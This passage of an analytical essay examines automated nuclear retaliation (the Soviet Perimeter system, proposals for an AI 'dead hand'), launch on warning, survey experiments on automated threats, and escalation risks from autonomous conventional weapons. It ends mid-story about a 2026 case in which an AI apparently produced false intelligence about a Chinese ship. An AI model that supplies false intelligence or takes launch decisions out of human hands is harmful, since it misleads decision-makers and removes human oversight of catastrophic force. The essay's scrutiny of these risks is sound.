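| Launch the missiles in silos | The missiles' own equipment | No |

### The veto in the bunker

Blair's 1993 account leaves little room for a human veto. A small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures, and the rest was "totally automated". In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews with Cold War planners, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, describes an even more automated system. He said in December 1992 that it was already in place and would launch every remaining missile with "no need for anyone to push a button", though leaders would switch it on only during a crisis.

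Nine months later, the missile designer Viktor Surikov contradicted him. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed an automatic trigger and that two of his superiors had approved it. But Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had then rejected it on Korobushin's own advice, and that it "was never realized".

Other evidence favours Surikov. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan was that leaders could activate Perimeter early and it would launch unless they sent an order to stop within a set time. Officials rejected this plan because they might not have been able to stop the process. Podvig adds that Soviet documents show the system never operated in an automatic mode. Korobushin was well placed to know, but he may have been describing the design instead of the system the Soviets deployed.

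It is still unknown how free the officers were to refuse. An officer ordered to launch under certain conditions can physically refuse, but the Soviet military presumably chose people who would obey. Such a veto would weaken deterrence only slightly. Suppose the equipment works 90% of the time and the officers obey 80% of the time. Retaliation then follows 72% of attacks, and replacing the officers with a machine would raise this only to 90%. Both figures are far above the 4.8% chance of retaliation needed to deter an attacker in the simple model.

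### What secrecy did to Perimeter's deterrent value

Perimeter could deter an attack only if American leaders knew about it. Podvig reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and warning the adversary that they had done so. This might have discouraged a strike on the leadership, but the idea did not get enough support. The Soviet Union also did not try to explain its launch procedures to the United States. Podvig doubts that an explanation would have helped, since Americans were sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

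Slate compared Perimeter to the secret machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. The comparison is fair when applied to the enemy's calculation. An American planner unaware of Perimeter who thought that killing the Soviet leaders would cut the chance of retaliation to 3% might have favoured an attack, even if Perimeter had kept the real chance at 72%.

But Perimeter may have made war less likely by changing what Soviet leaders would do. If they were sure that someone would retaliate after their deaths, they did not have to launch at the first alarm. They could send the preliminary command and wait to see whether anything exploded. This benefit did not depend on what the Americans knew. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, was still defending the system in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), where he called it "very, very nice".

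Perimeter gave the Soviet Union no help in lesser disputes because it responded only to nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. An opponent in a crisis over Berlin or Cuba could ignore it as long as the crisis did not reach that point. Perimeter addressed doubts about the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, rather than the doubts about a state's willingness to retaliate that Schelling's threat addresses.

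### Launch on warning

A state with a policy of launch on warning fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its leaders keep a veto, but they have only minutes to decide whether to use it, based on radar and satellite data alone.

| Policy | Evidence needed before launch | Could a false alarm from radars and satellites be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Radar or satellite data | Yes |
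| Launch under attack | The first nuclear explosions | No |
| Retaliation after riding out the attack | The attack itself | No |
| Perimeter | Nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders | No |

According to Korobushin's figures, Soviet radars could confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, the launch order took 13 seconds to reach the missile sites, and the missiles needed a minute to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, they would have had less than three minutes to spare.

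Perimeter was more automatic than launch on warning but arguably less likely to start a war by mistake, because it waited for explosions. Safety depends on the evidence a system requires as well as the number of steps it leaves to people. A launch-on-warning policy leaves the most important step to a person who has very little evidence on which to base a decision.

Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union had a policy of launch on warning. Blair wrote that it adopted one after the United States did. Korobushin said his main aim was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and Surikov claimed that Soviet leaders planned to strike first because they doubted that their missiles and communications would survive. By contrast, Podvig writes that a Soviet commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and chose to ride out an attack instead, because American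 missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force and Soviet radars could not detect incoming warheads early enough. In the early 1980s, he writes, the military began hardening its missiles so that they could launch during an attack, but still only after the first explosions.

Distinguishing the Soviet system's capabilities from leaders' reliance on them makes these accounts easier to reconcile. Podvig accepts that the system was technically capable of launch on warning, but disputes that leaders relied on it. The capability alone may worry an opponent, who cannot know how leaders would use it when frightened.

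Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine openly reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if there was "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and that the basic procedures are probably unchanged. If so, the wording is closer to Schelling's threat than Perimeter was, because Russia is publicly warning its opponents that a large air operation could set off a nuclear war. But a false alarm can also happen when no one is attacking, and that risk gives Russia no leverage.

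### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater drones were shortening the time a president would have to respond. An attack might destroy the command system before anyone could order retaliation, or push the president into a bad decision. They proposed a system that would use artificial intelligence to detect an attack, select a response leaders had chosen in advance and direct the forces.

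Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, rejected the idea a month later. He favoured using AI widely in the military, but not in nuclear command. *Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), collects the main objections to automated launch. A computer can malfunction, as the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX did in fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Machine-learning systems are harder to understand than the fixed rules of a system like Perimeter, and there are almost no data from real nuclear wars to train them on. People may trust a machine too much to question it, or have no time to correct it. An enemy or a terrorist group might also hack the system.

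These objections are strongest against a machine that makes the final decision. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a hurried president makes mistakes too. But their argument that a president would have too little time is weaker for a country with missile submarines, which do not have to fire within minutes to survive. If an attack killed the president, the United States could arrange for surviving officers to take over after confirmed explosions, roughly as Perimeter did, without needing a computer that decides faster than a person. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a summary of their research for the same magazine, recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy, which would also give a state less reason to automate.

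### An automated threat over Estonia

Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to respond to an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also help an aggressor. They proposed that a leader who hands the decision to a computer has in effect given up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. They tested this idea with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom.

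The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

Respondents then read one of two continuations. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin announced that an artificial intelligence system would launch a nuclear weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision, and the agencies confirmed that Russia had turned the system on. A third version contained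 only an implicit threat, which was less credible and less effective than either explicit threat.

For the later samples, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include some way to override it. They also showed each Member of Parliament (MP) both versions in random order, to get more information from a small group.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
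|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person compared | One | One | Both |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | None, about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
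| Effect on the perceived chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant effect |

In the first sample, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42% and 47%, so a large share were willing to defy either threat. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make respondents more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because any nuclear threat had already shifted opinion about as much as it could.

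Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed out, which is close to the standing risk in the simple model. Automation raised this risk by about as much as it raised the chance of nuclear use if NATO intervened, so the difference between the two, the conditional risk, hardly changed. Under this model, automation should therefore have added very little leverage.

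Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself make a target back down. This makes sense if the target expects Russia to switch off the system once NATO gives way. If the system stays on, staying out of Estonia does nothing to prevent an accident. Survey respondents were not told whether Russia would switch it off, and they may have reacted only to a more frightening situation.

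Automation may still affect support for backing down, despite the second sample's weaker result. If automation lowers support for intervention from 47% to 42%, a study with a yes-or-no question needs about 1,550 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Schwartz and Horowitz used a more sensitive seven-point scale, but a sample of 1,060 could still easily miss a small effect.

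### Why did the MPs back down?

The MPs were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Automation is supposed to deter by making a threat more credible, so this result fits the theory poorly.

The first of Schwartz and Horowitz's two explanations is that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, which was unfamiliar and could not be reasoned with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. But a person who cares only about the average loss should treat a firm estimate of 39% the same as an uncertain one, so this explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself.

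They also suggest that an unprecedented automated threat would give MPs a better excuse for backing down. This fits Powell's definition of resolve, which includes the cost of backing down. If a good excuse halved that cost in the earlier example, the risk the target would accept would fall from 9.5% to 7.1%. Automation could then help the threatener even if nobody thought it made nuclear war more likely.

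The result could also be due to chance. Nine points is roughly ten of the 117 MPs, and the p-value is about 0.02. With three outcomes to test, a common correction would require a p-value of about 0.017, which the result narrowly misses. The MPs also saw both versions, which made the difference between them obvious and may have encouraged some to answer differently. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds such designs reliable, but a larger sample of officials would be more convincing.

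The survey told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system existed and was running, which a real government would struggle to establish. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would be unlikely to show its enemy the source code and would have good reason to bluff, because a bluff offers the leverage without the danger. Leaders also dislike giving up control, which makes a claim to have such a system harder to believe. A leader's public statements and spies' reports might help settle whether the claim is true.

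However, a target does not have to be certain that the system is real. If NATO thought there was a 10% chance that it was real, and was sure that a real system would launch if NATO intervened, NATO would see a 10% risk of a launch from intervening. This is numerically similar to Schelling's threat, but the target is guessing about a secret that the threatener knows.

### An experiment on the middle path

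In the automated version, a machine is certain to retaliate, much like a small doomsday machine that can be switched on. No one in the three samples considered a random mechanism like the roulette box, or a partly automatic one like Perimeter. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a threat can work while leaving the outcome uncertain.

A better test would add versions in which the outcome depends on chance or on someone other than Putin.

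| Version | What happens if NATO crosses the line |
|---|---|
| Human decision | Putin decides whether to launch |
| Certain automatic response | A computer launches a weapon |
| Automatic lottery | A computer launches a weapon with a stated probability, such as 5% or 20% |
| Semi-automatic response | A computer detects the attack, and an officer in a bunker decides |
| Loosened control | Commanders near the fighting have usable weapons, and Putin may be unable to restrain them |

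If Schelling is right, many people who would ignore Putin's own threat should back down when faced with a 20% lottery. Comparing this lottery with the 5% lottery and the certain response would show how much leverage each increase in risk adds. The semi-automatic version would show whether people see an unknown officer as a safeguard or as another danger.

The experiment should also vary what happens if NATO backs down. Some respondents would learn that Russia would then switch the system off, and others that it would stay on. If conditional risk is what matters, only the first group would have a strong reason to back down. Every respondent would estimate the chance of nuclear use with and without intervention.

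Researchers could also tell some respondents that experts put the risk at 20%, whether a person or a machine controls the weapon. If the machine still made respondents more willing to back down, the reason would be something other than the probability, such as a dislike of machines or the better excuse a machine gives them for backing down. The result would help to explain the MPs' answers.

### Pledges of human control

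Some nuclear states have promised not to build such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not. They do not place India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea in either group. The American, British and French governments made a joint commitment in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe as an informal understanding.

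The pledges rule out automatic retaliation but allow most of the ways to create a shared risk. A state that promises a person will decide can still automate its sensors, its analysis of warnings and the delivery of its orders. It can also launch on warning, even if the president has only a few minutes and relies entirely on what a computer reports. A Perimeter-like system would arguably comply too, as long as an officer in the bunker had to give the order.

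By late 2026, the discussion had turned to what human control should require in practice. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz had proposed that more of the nuclear states join a legally binding agreement and write it into their own laws. They admitted that checking compliance might be impossible, but thought a formal promise would give cheating more serious consequences. States could also threaten sanctions against any government they caught building an automated system.

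The proposal comes at a bad time for arms control, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired. Russia's signature would matter most, because Russia is the only country known to have built a system like Perimeter, which may still be active in some form.

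## Autonomous conventional weapons close to a rival's forces

The pledges of human control cover only nuclear weapons. A state that has made such a pledge can still send drones, uncrewed ships and automated defences close to a rival's forces, where a machine's mistake could start a fight that neither government wanted. If the rival can reduce that danger by backing off, the machines could be a source of chance in Schelling's sense, well below the nuclear level.

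Autonomy and the absence of a crew have opposite effects on such a threat. Autonomy loosens leaders' control over the use of force, which makes a clash more likely to spread. When an enemy destroys a weapon with no crew, nobody on board dies, so its owner has less reason to fight back. A weapon can have one feature without the other. A Predator drone has no crew on board, but a person flies it remotely. A destroyer has a large crew and may carry missile defences that can fire by themselves.

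### Three degrees of autonomy

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage a target" without further human intervention. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, quotes this definition and distinguishes three ways of operating such weapons.

| Usual name | What the person does | Example |
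|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each attack | A drone whose remote crew decides when to fire |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can interrupt | A ship's missile defence with an operator ready to stop it |
| Human out of the loop | Nothing, once the system is on | A vehicle's defence that shoots at incoming rockets |

Some weapons can work in more than one of these ways, and a commander can change the setting during a crisis. The power to interrupt also depends on the time available to use it, so an operator who has only two seconds to stop a missile has no effective veto.

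### How machines could widen a clash

A clash might begin when an automated defence mistakes a passing aircraft for an attacker. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a wargame experiment with more than 100 national security experts, uses a similar accident, in which an autonomous weapon set to full automatic fire in the Taiwan Strait misfires and causes Chinese casualties.

When weapons return fire automatically, the reply may come faster than commanders can follow. Suppose two automated systems exchange fire every 30 seconds, and each exchange has a 1% chance of widening the war, for example by sinking a crewed ship. If leaders need half an hour to find out what is happening and order a halt, the chance that the war has widened by then is 45%. If people have to approve each reply, and this slows the pace to one exchange every ten minutes, the chance is 3%. Nalebuff's neutrality result does not apply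 here, because neither side can quit during that half hour.

The two systems may also misread each other. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a machine programmed to exploit every tactical opening might treat a pause in enemy operations as a chance to advance, even if the enemy meant it as an invitation to talk. The machine might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack.

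Finally, autonomous weapons may destroy something whose loss makes a rival's leaders feel bound to retaliate. Laird imagines a war around 2030 in which NATO uses swarms of these weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, as part of a campaign to drive Russian troops out of the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same kinds of radar and communications as these targets. Strikes that NATO considers a normal part of a conventional campaign might look to Moscow like the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal, and Russian leaders might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

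In the earlier formula *q* = *a* × *h*, autonomy mainly raises *a*, the chance of a serious incident. A person still decides whether to answer with nuclear weapons, so Powell's objection remains. Autonomy could also raise *h* if it leaves that person less time and worse information.

### The flash crash of 2010

People who worry about machines reacting to each other often point to the stock market. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz use it to illustrate how computers can do damage before anyone has time to correct them. They also say the comparison fails because the market recovered, whereas nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon. The loss of a ship and its crew could not be fully repaired either.

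A "flash war" would also be worse than a flash crash because two hostile navies have no common authority that can switch off both sides' weapons. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some of the trades afterwards.

In another respect the analogy exaggerates the danger, because share prices can move as fast as computers can send orders, while drones have to fly to their targets and ships run out of missiles. Half an hour of uninterrupted fire, as in the example above, might exhaust both sides' ammunition. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used wargames to examine the fear of flash wars and found that human decisions remained central. Speed is most dangerous in cyber operations and missile defence, where machines have to act within seconds, and matters less in a blockade that lasts for weeks.

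### Does the loss of a drone commit anyone?

Two incidents in 2015 suggest that an uncrewed force makes a poor tripwire. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) begins with this contrast and calls the idea behind it "remote-controlled restraint".

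Lin-Greenberg used seven short wargames, played by 28 people with military experience, to compare responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. Each team of three to five acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia is in a territorial dispute with an American ally and shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. Four randomly chosen teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

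| What the teams said or recommended | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. The result is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, even with so few games. A survey of 158 American officers also found that they preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Putting people at risk therefore seems to affect the response even if they survive.

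Three of the four teams that lost a drone still worried about looking weak. One of them planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The fighters would have put pilots at risk, so this team in effect replaced an uncrewed tripwire with a crewed one.

The games had no opposing team, so they show how people respond to a first loss but not whether the restraint would last. The players were also Americans advising a military commander, and an elected leader might respond differently. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike and said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The episode fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, but it also shows that losing a drone can bring a government close to using force.

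Restraint after a loss may encourage more clashes. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation. Boston University's report on Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* describes the expected result as more frequent but less intense confrontations. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, also expect more small conflicts between well-matched rivals and warn that these could escalate.

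The net effect of uncrewed forces on the risk of war depends on how many more clashes there are. Suppose two rivals have two clashes a year between crewed forces, each with a 5% chance of leading to war, for a yearly risk of about 10%. If uncrewed forces have ten clashes a year, each with a 0.5% chance, the yearly risk is about 5%. Uncrewed forces would need more than twenty clashes a year to be as dangerous as the crewed forces.

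This weakens a threat, because a clash that is unlikely to spread does not frighten the target much. Some of Lin-Greenberg's players seem to have understood this. When they could send either a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed bomber, they sometimes chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019). Many teams asked to send both.

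An armed autonomous force could work as a different kind of tripwire. If it fires on anyone who enters an area, the attacker suffers losses whether or not the defender's leaders want to fight. This works even if the defender doesn't care about losing the machines, but the defender must accept that they may kill people from the other side, whose government may then feel bound to respond. Lin-Greenberg's wargames did not test this case, because the drone in them was unarmed and under human control.

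### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

Yuna Wong and colleagues ran a wargame at RAND in which machines made decisions, for their 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Wong describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

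The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the main moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser. Japan and the United States then held naval exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China watched but did not respond. It then followed its AI's instructions and blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer. The Americans could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed.

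China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had gone on.

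RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves points to other causes. An AI recommended a blockade that its opponents could not interpret, and both sides found it easy to attack objects with nobody on board. People then chose to sink the submarine. Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature", as Lin-Greenberg's results would suggest. Nobody died in the early losses because the forces were uncrewed, but those forces also drew both sides into a contest that soon put crewed vessels at risk.

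RAND's researchers thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as was mostly the case on the American and Japanese side. They thought it was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves. If that is typical, a state that wants leverage in a crisis has a reason to choose the more dangerous one.

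The game also contains something close to a deliberate threat that leaves something to chance. According to RAND, players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A fleet whose defences fire without human approval is riskier to approach, and an opponent can avoid the risk by staying away. China left the exercise alone, but nothing indicates that the autonomous settings were the reason, and it attacked the same fleets later. RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both findings are tentative because they come from one game.

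### Horowitz on the fear of losing quickly

Michael Horowitz argued in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article on deterrence, that autonomous weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war before any machine makes a mistake. Militaries want these weapons partly because they can act faster than an opponent can respond. But NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz saying that a country that can win faster can also lose faster. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that it will have no time to decide about nuclear weapons, and so have a reason to adopt launch on warning or predelegation.

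This would connect a conventional clash to nuclear war much as Schelling described, because the enemy would know that even a limited attack might set off a hurried decision. The total risk depends on both how long the war lasts and how quickly nuclear escalation becomes likely during it. In Schram's model, an evenly matched war with the values used earlier has a 2.4% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If machines make the war end twice as fast and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1.2%. If the rate of nuclear escalation also doubles, the chance returns to 2.4%, and if it triples, the chance is 3.6%. Horowitz's argument therefore holds only if frightened governments loosen their nuclear command enough to outweigh the effect of a shorter war.

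*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) restates the argument and gives several reasons to doubt it. Nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat. Faster detection of an attack could give leaders more time to think. Militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have strong reasons not to automate everything. Horowitz now expects the outcome to depend mostly on how confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. A more confident state should take fewer risks with AI.

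The danger is greatest for states with small or vulnerable arsenals. Machine speed is also a poor source of leverage between the United States and Russia, because their submarines give them time to wait.

### Machines between rival forces today

Rival forces already meet uncrewed craft at close range. In 2023 Russian pilots harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and forced it to crash. The United States did not strike back. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* compares this with a 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew after they made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. Humans controlled the drone remotely, so neither incident involved autonomous use of force.

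The rules for such encounters assume that people are on board. Some require lookouts, which an uncrewed boat cannot have, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security, worked with the Hoover Institution on a game about this problem, set six years ahead in the South China Sea. In the game, an American carrier group was supporting the Philippines, and both the United States and China had large uncrewed forces. The players concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own machines even if China did not. Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, so that states could share information about where they deploy such systems.

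More recent work concentrates on Taiwan. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) considers how submarine drones might help defend the island. Joshua Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Vox, June 2026) describes a Hoover Institution wargame he took part in during autumn 2025, in which an AI-enabled defensive system sends a crisis over Taiwan out of control. Congressional staff and China specialists played Chinese military leaders. Such exercises show how people might respond to an accident of this kind, but not how often one would happen.

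In a more cautious assessment of the technology, the Belfer Center judged that the fully autonomous weapons planned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from being ready. It also thought that American leaders would probably limit the weapons' use against a Chinese blockade because of the danger of escalation. Schelling, by contrast, would have seen that danger as a possible source of pressure on China.

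None of these studies reports a state that has deliberately used loosely controlled autonomous weapons as a threat. The closest familiar weapon is a naval minefield, which sinks a ship without anyone deciding to sink it. But a minefield stays where its owner put it and does not react to the enemy's next move, so its owner knows fairly well what it will do.

A threat that relies on autonomous conventional weapons would face the same obstacles as an automated nuclear one, since a rival can hardly see a weapon's autonomy setting and most leaders want more control over their forces. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) applies Schelling's theory to AI-enabled conflicts and concludes that the risks outweigh any likely bargaining gains. The argument is deductive, as Johnson acknowledges, and stronger for weapons near nuclear forces than for a few armed boats around a reef.

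Johnson also suggests that stepping back hurts a leader's reputation less when neither leader controls the danger. This resembles the excuse that an automated threat may have given the British MPs. But the threatener could use the same excuse, recalling the machines and describing the recall as a safety measure.

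## Whether a rival can perceive and price the risk

The roulette box puts pressure on Soviet leaders only because its owner has shown it to them. If they had never heard of it, the wheel could still start a war, but they would have no reason to give way. A risk that comes from software likewise puts pressure on its target only if the target knows that the danger exists, roughly how large it is and what will end it.

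The target does not need to know the exact risk, because in the simple model it gives way if it believes that the risk exceeds 4.8%. Estimates of 5% and 50% therefore have the same effect. The threatener can also allow for some underestimation by creating more risk. If the target sees only half of the real risk, the threatener has to create a risk of 9.5%. With a one in five chance that the target is unyielding, this lowers the threatener's average payoff only from 7.0 to 6.1. But the same threatener cannot bear a risk above 40%, so it has no usable threat if the target sees less than about an eighth of the real risk.

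### What happens when the target gets the risk wrong

Suppose the real risk of disaster is 1% if the target complies and 10% if it defies. As before, the target gains 5 by defying safely and loses 100 in a disaster. In the table, the target can also strike first, and is then assumed to lose 40, because a surprise attack would destroy many but not all of the threatener's weapons.

| Risk the target expects if it complies | Risk it expects if it defies | Value of complying | Value of defying | Value of striking first | What the target does |
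|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | −1 | −5.5 | −40 | Gives way |
| 1% | 2% | −1 | 2.9 | −40 | Defies |
| 1% | 60% | −1 | −58 | −40 | Gives way |
| 50% | 60% | −50 | −58 | −40 | Strikes first |

Suppose defiance carries a 10% risk of war, but the target thinks the risk is 2% and defies. Both sides then face the 10% risk, and the threatener has gained nothing. If the target exaggerates only the risk of defying, and puts it at 60%, the threatener benefits because it gets the effect of a 60% risk while running a much smaller one. It is dangerous for the target to exaggerate the standing risk, which is the chance that the automatic systems start a war whatever the target does, because it may then decide to destroy them first.

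If the threatener's nuclear forces could survive an attack, a target that struck first would lose about 100, so striking would never be worthwhile. Conventional machines are more tempting to attack. If destroying a group of armed drones meant a loss of 3, a government would do it once it thought that leaving them alone carried a risk above 3%. The danger grows if both sides have such machines, because each may attack out of fear that the other is about to. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", a phrase that Johnson applies to crises involving AI.

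### Why software is harder to read than a roulette wheel

Johnson notes that an automatic device like Schelling's box could deter better by reducing ambiguity, but only if its owner has clearly explained the terms to the other side, which is much easier with a wheel than with a computer program.

| What the target wants to know | Roulette box | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Is it switched on? | The owner can show the wheel turning | The setting is invisible from outside |
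| What are the odds? | Anyone can count the numbers on the wheel | They vary with the situation, the software version and the opponent |
| Can the owner stop it? | The owner can demonstrate that they can't | The owner can hide an override or restore it later |
| What will end the danger? | Meeting the owner's demands | Behaviour that the software recognises as harmless |

A destroyer whose missile defence waits for an operator's approval looks the same to a rival as one whose defence fires automatically. The players in RAND's wargame changed their autonomy settings to signal resolve, but a real navy would first have to convince its rival that the settings had changed.

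A hidden override also brings back the need to guess at motives, which Schelling wanted to avoid, because the target has to judge whether the owner would use the override as well as how often the machine will fail.

Even an honest builder may not know the failure rate, because serious failures are rare and tests can't reproduce a war. The builder needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. After a software update, the builder has to repeat the trials.

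The opponent can also change the odds. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese training in "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's systems. Unlike the odds on a roulette wheel, a weapon's error rate may depend on how well the opponent has learned to fool it. An opponent that can make the weapon miss real threats also has an alternative to giving way.

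*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These documents show a rival which AI technologies the military wants, but not how a commander at sea has set a particular system.

### Reasons to misstate control

A government that wants leverage has a reason to tell its enemy that control is loose, even if it is tight. Khrushchev did this when he said that Soviet rockets would fly automatically. Such a government also wants allies, voters and its own officers to think that control is tight. President Lyndon Johnson denied that American commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons, although some did. An enemy that hears both kinds of statement has good reason to discount them.

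It can be hard even to establish what governments have promised. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz named only four, not including Russia. The totals may differ because they rest on different standards for how firm a statement must be, and a rival would also need to judge that firmness.

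Leaders may also misstate their control without lying. According to Johnson, they tend to overrate both their own control over events and their adversaries' discipline. The threatener may believe that its forces are under control, and the target may believe it too.

### The Chinese ship in the Middle East

A danger of this kind arose in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, and the rival apparently did not see it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

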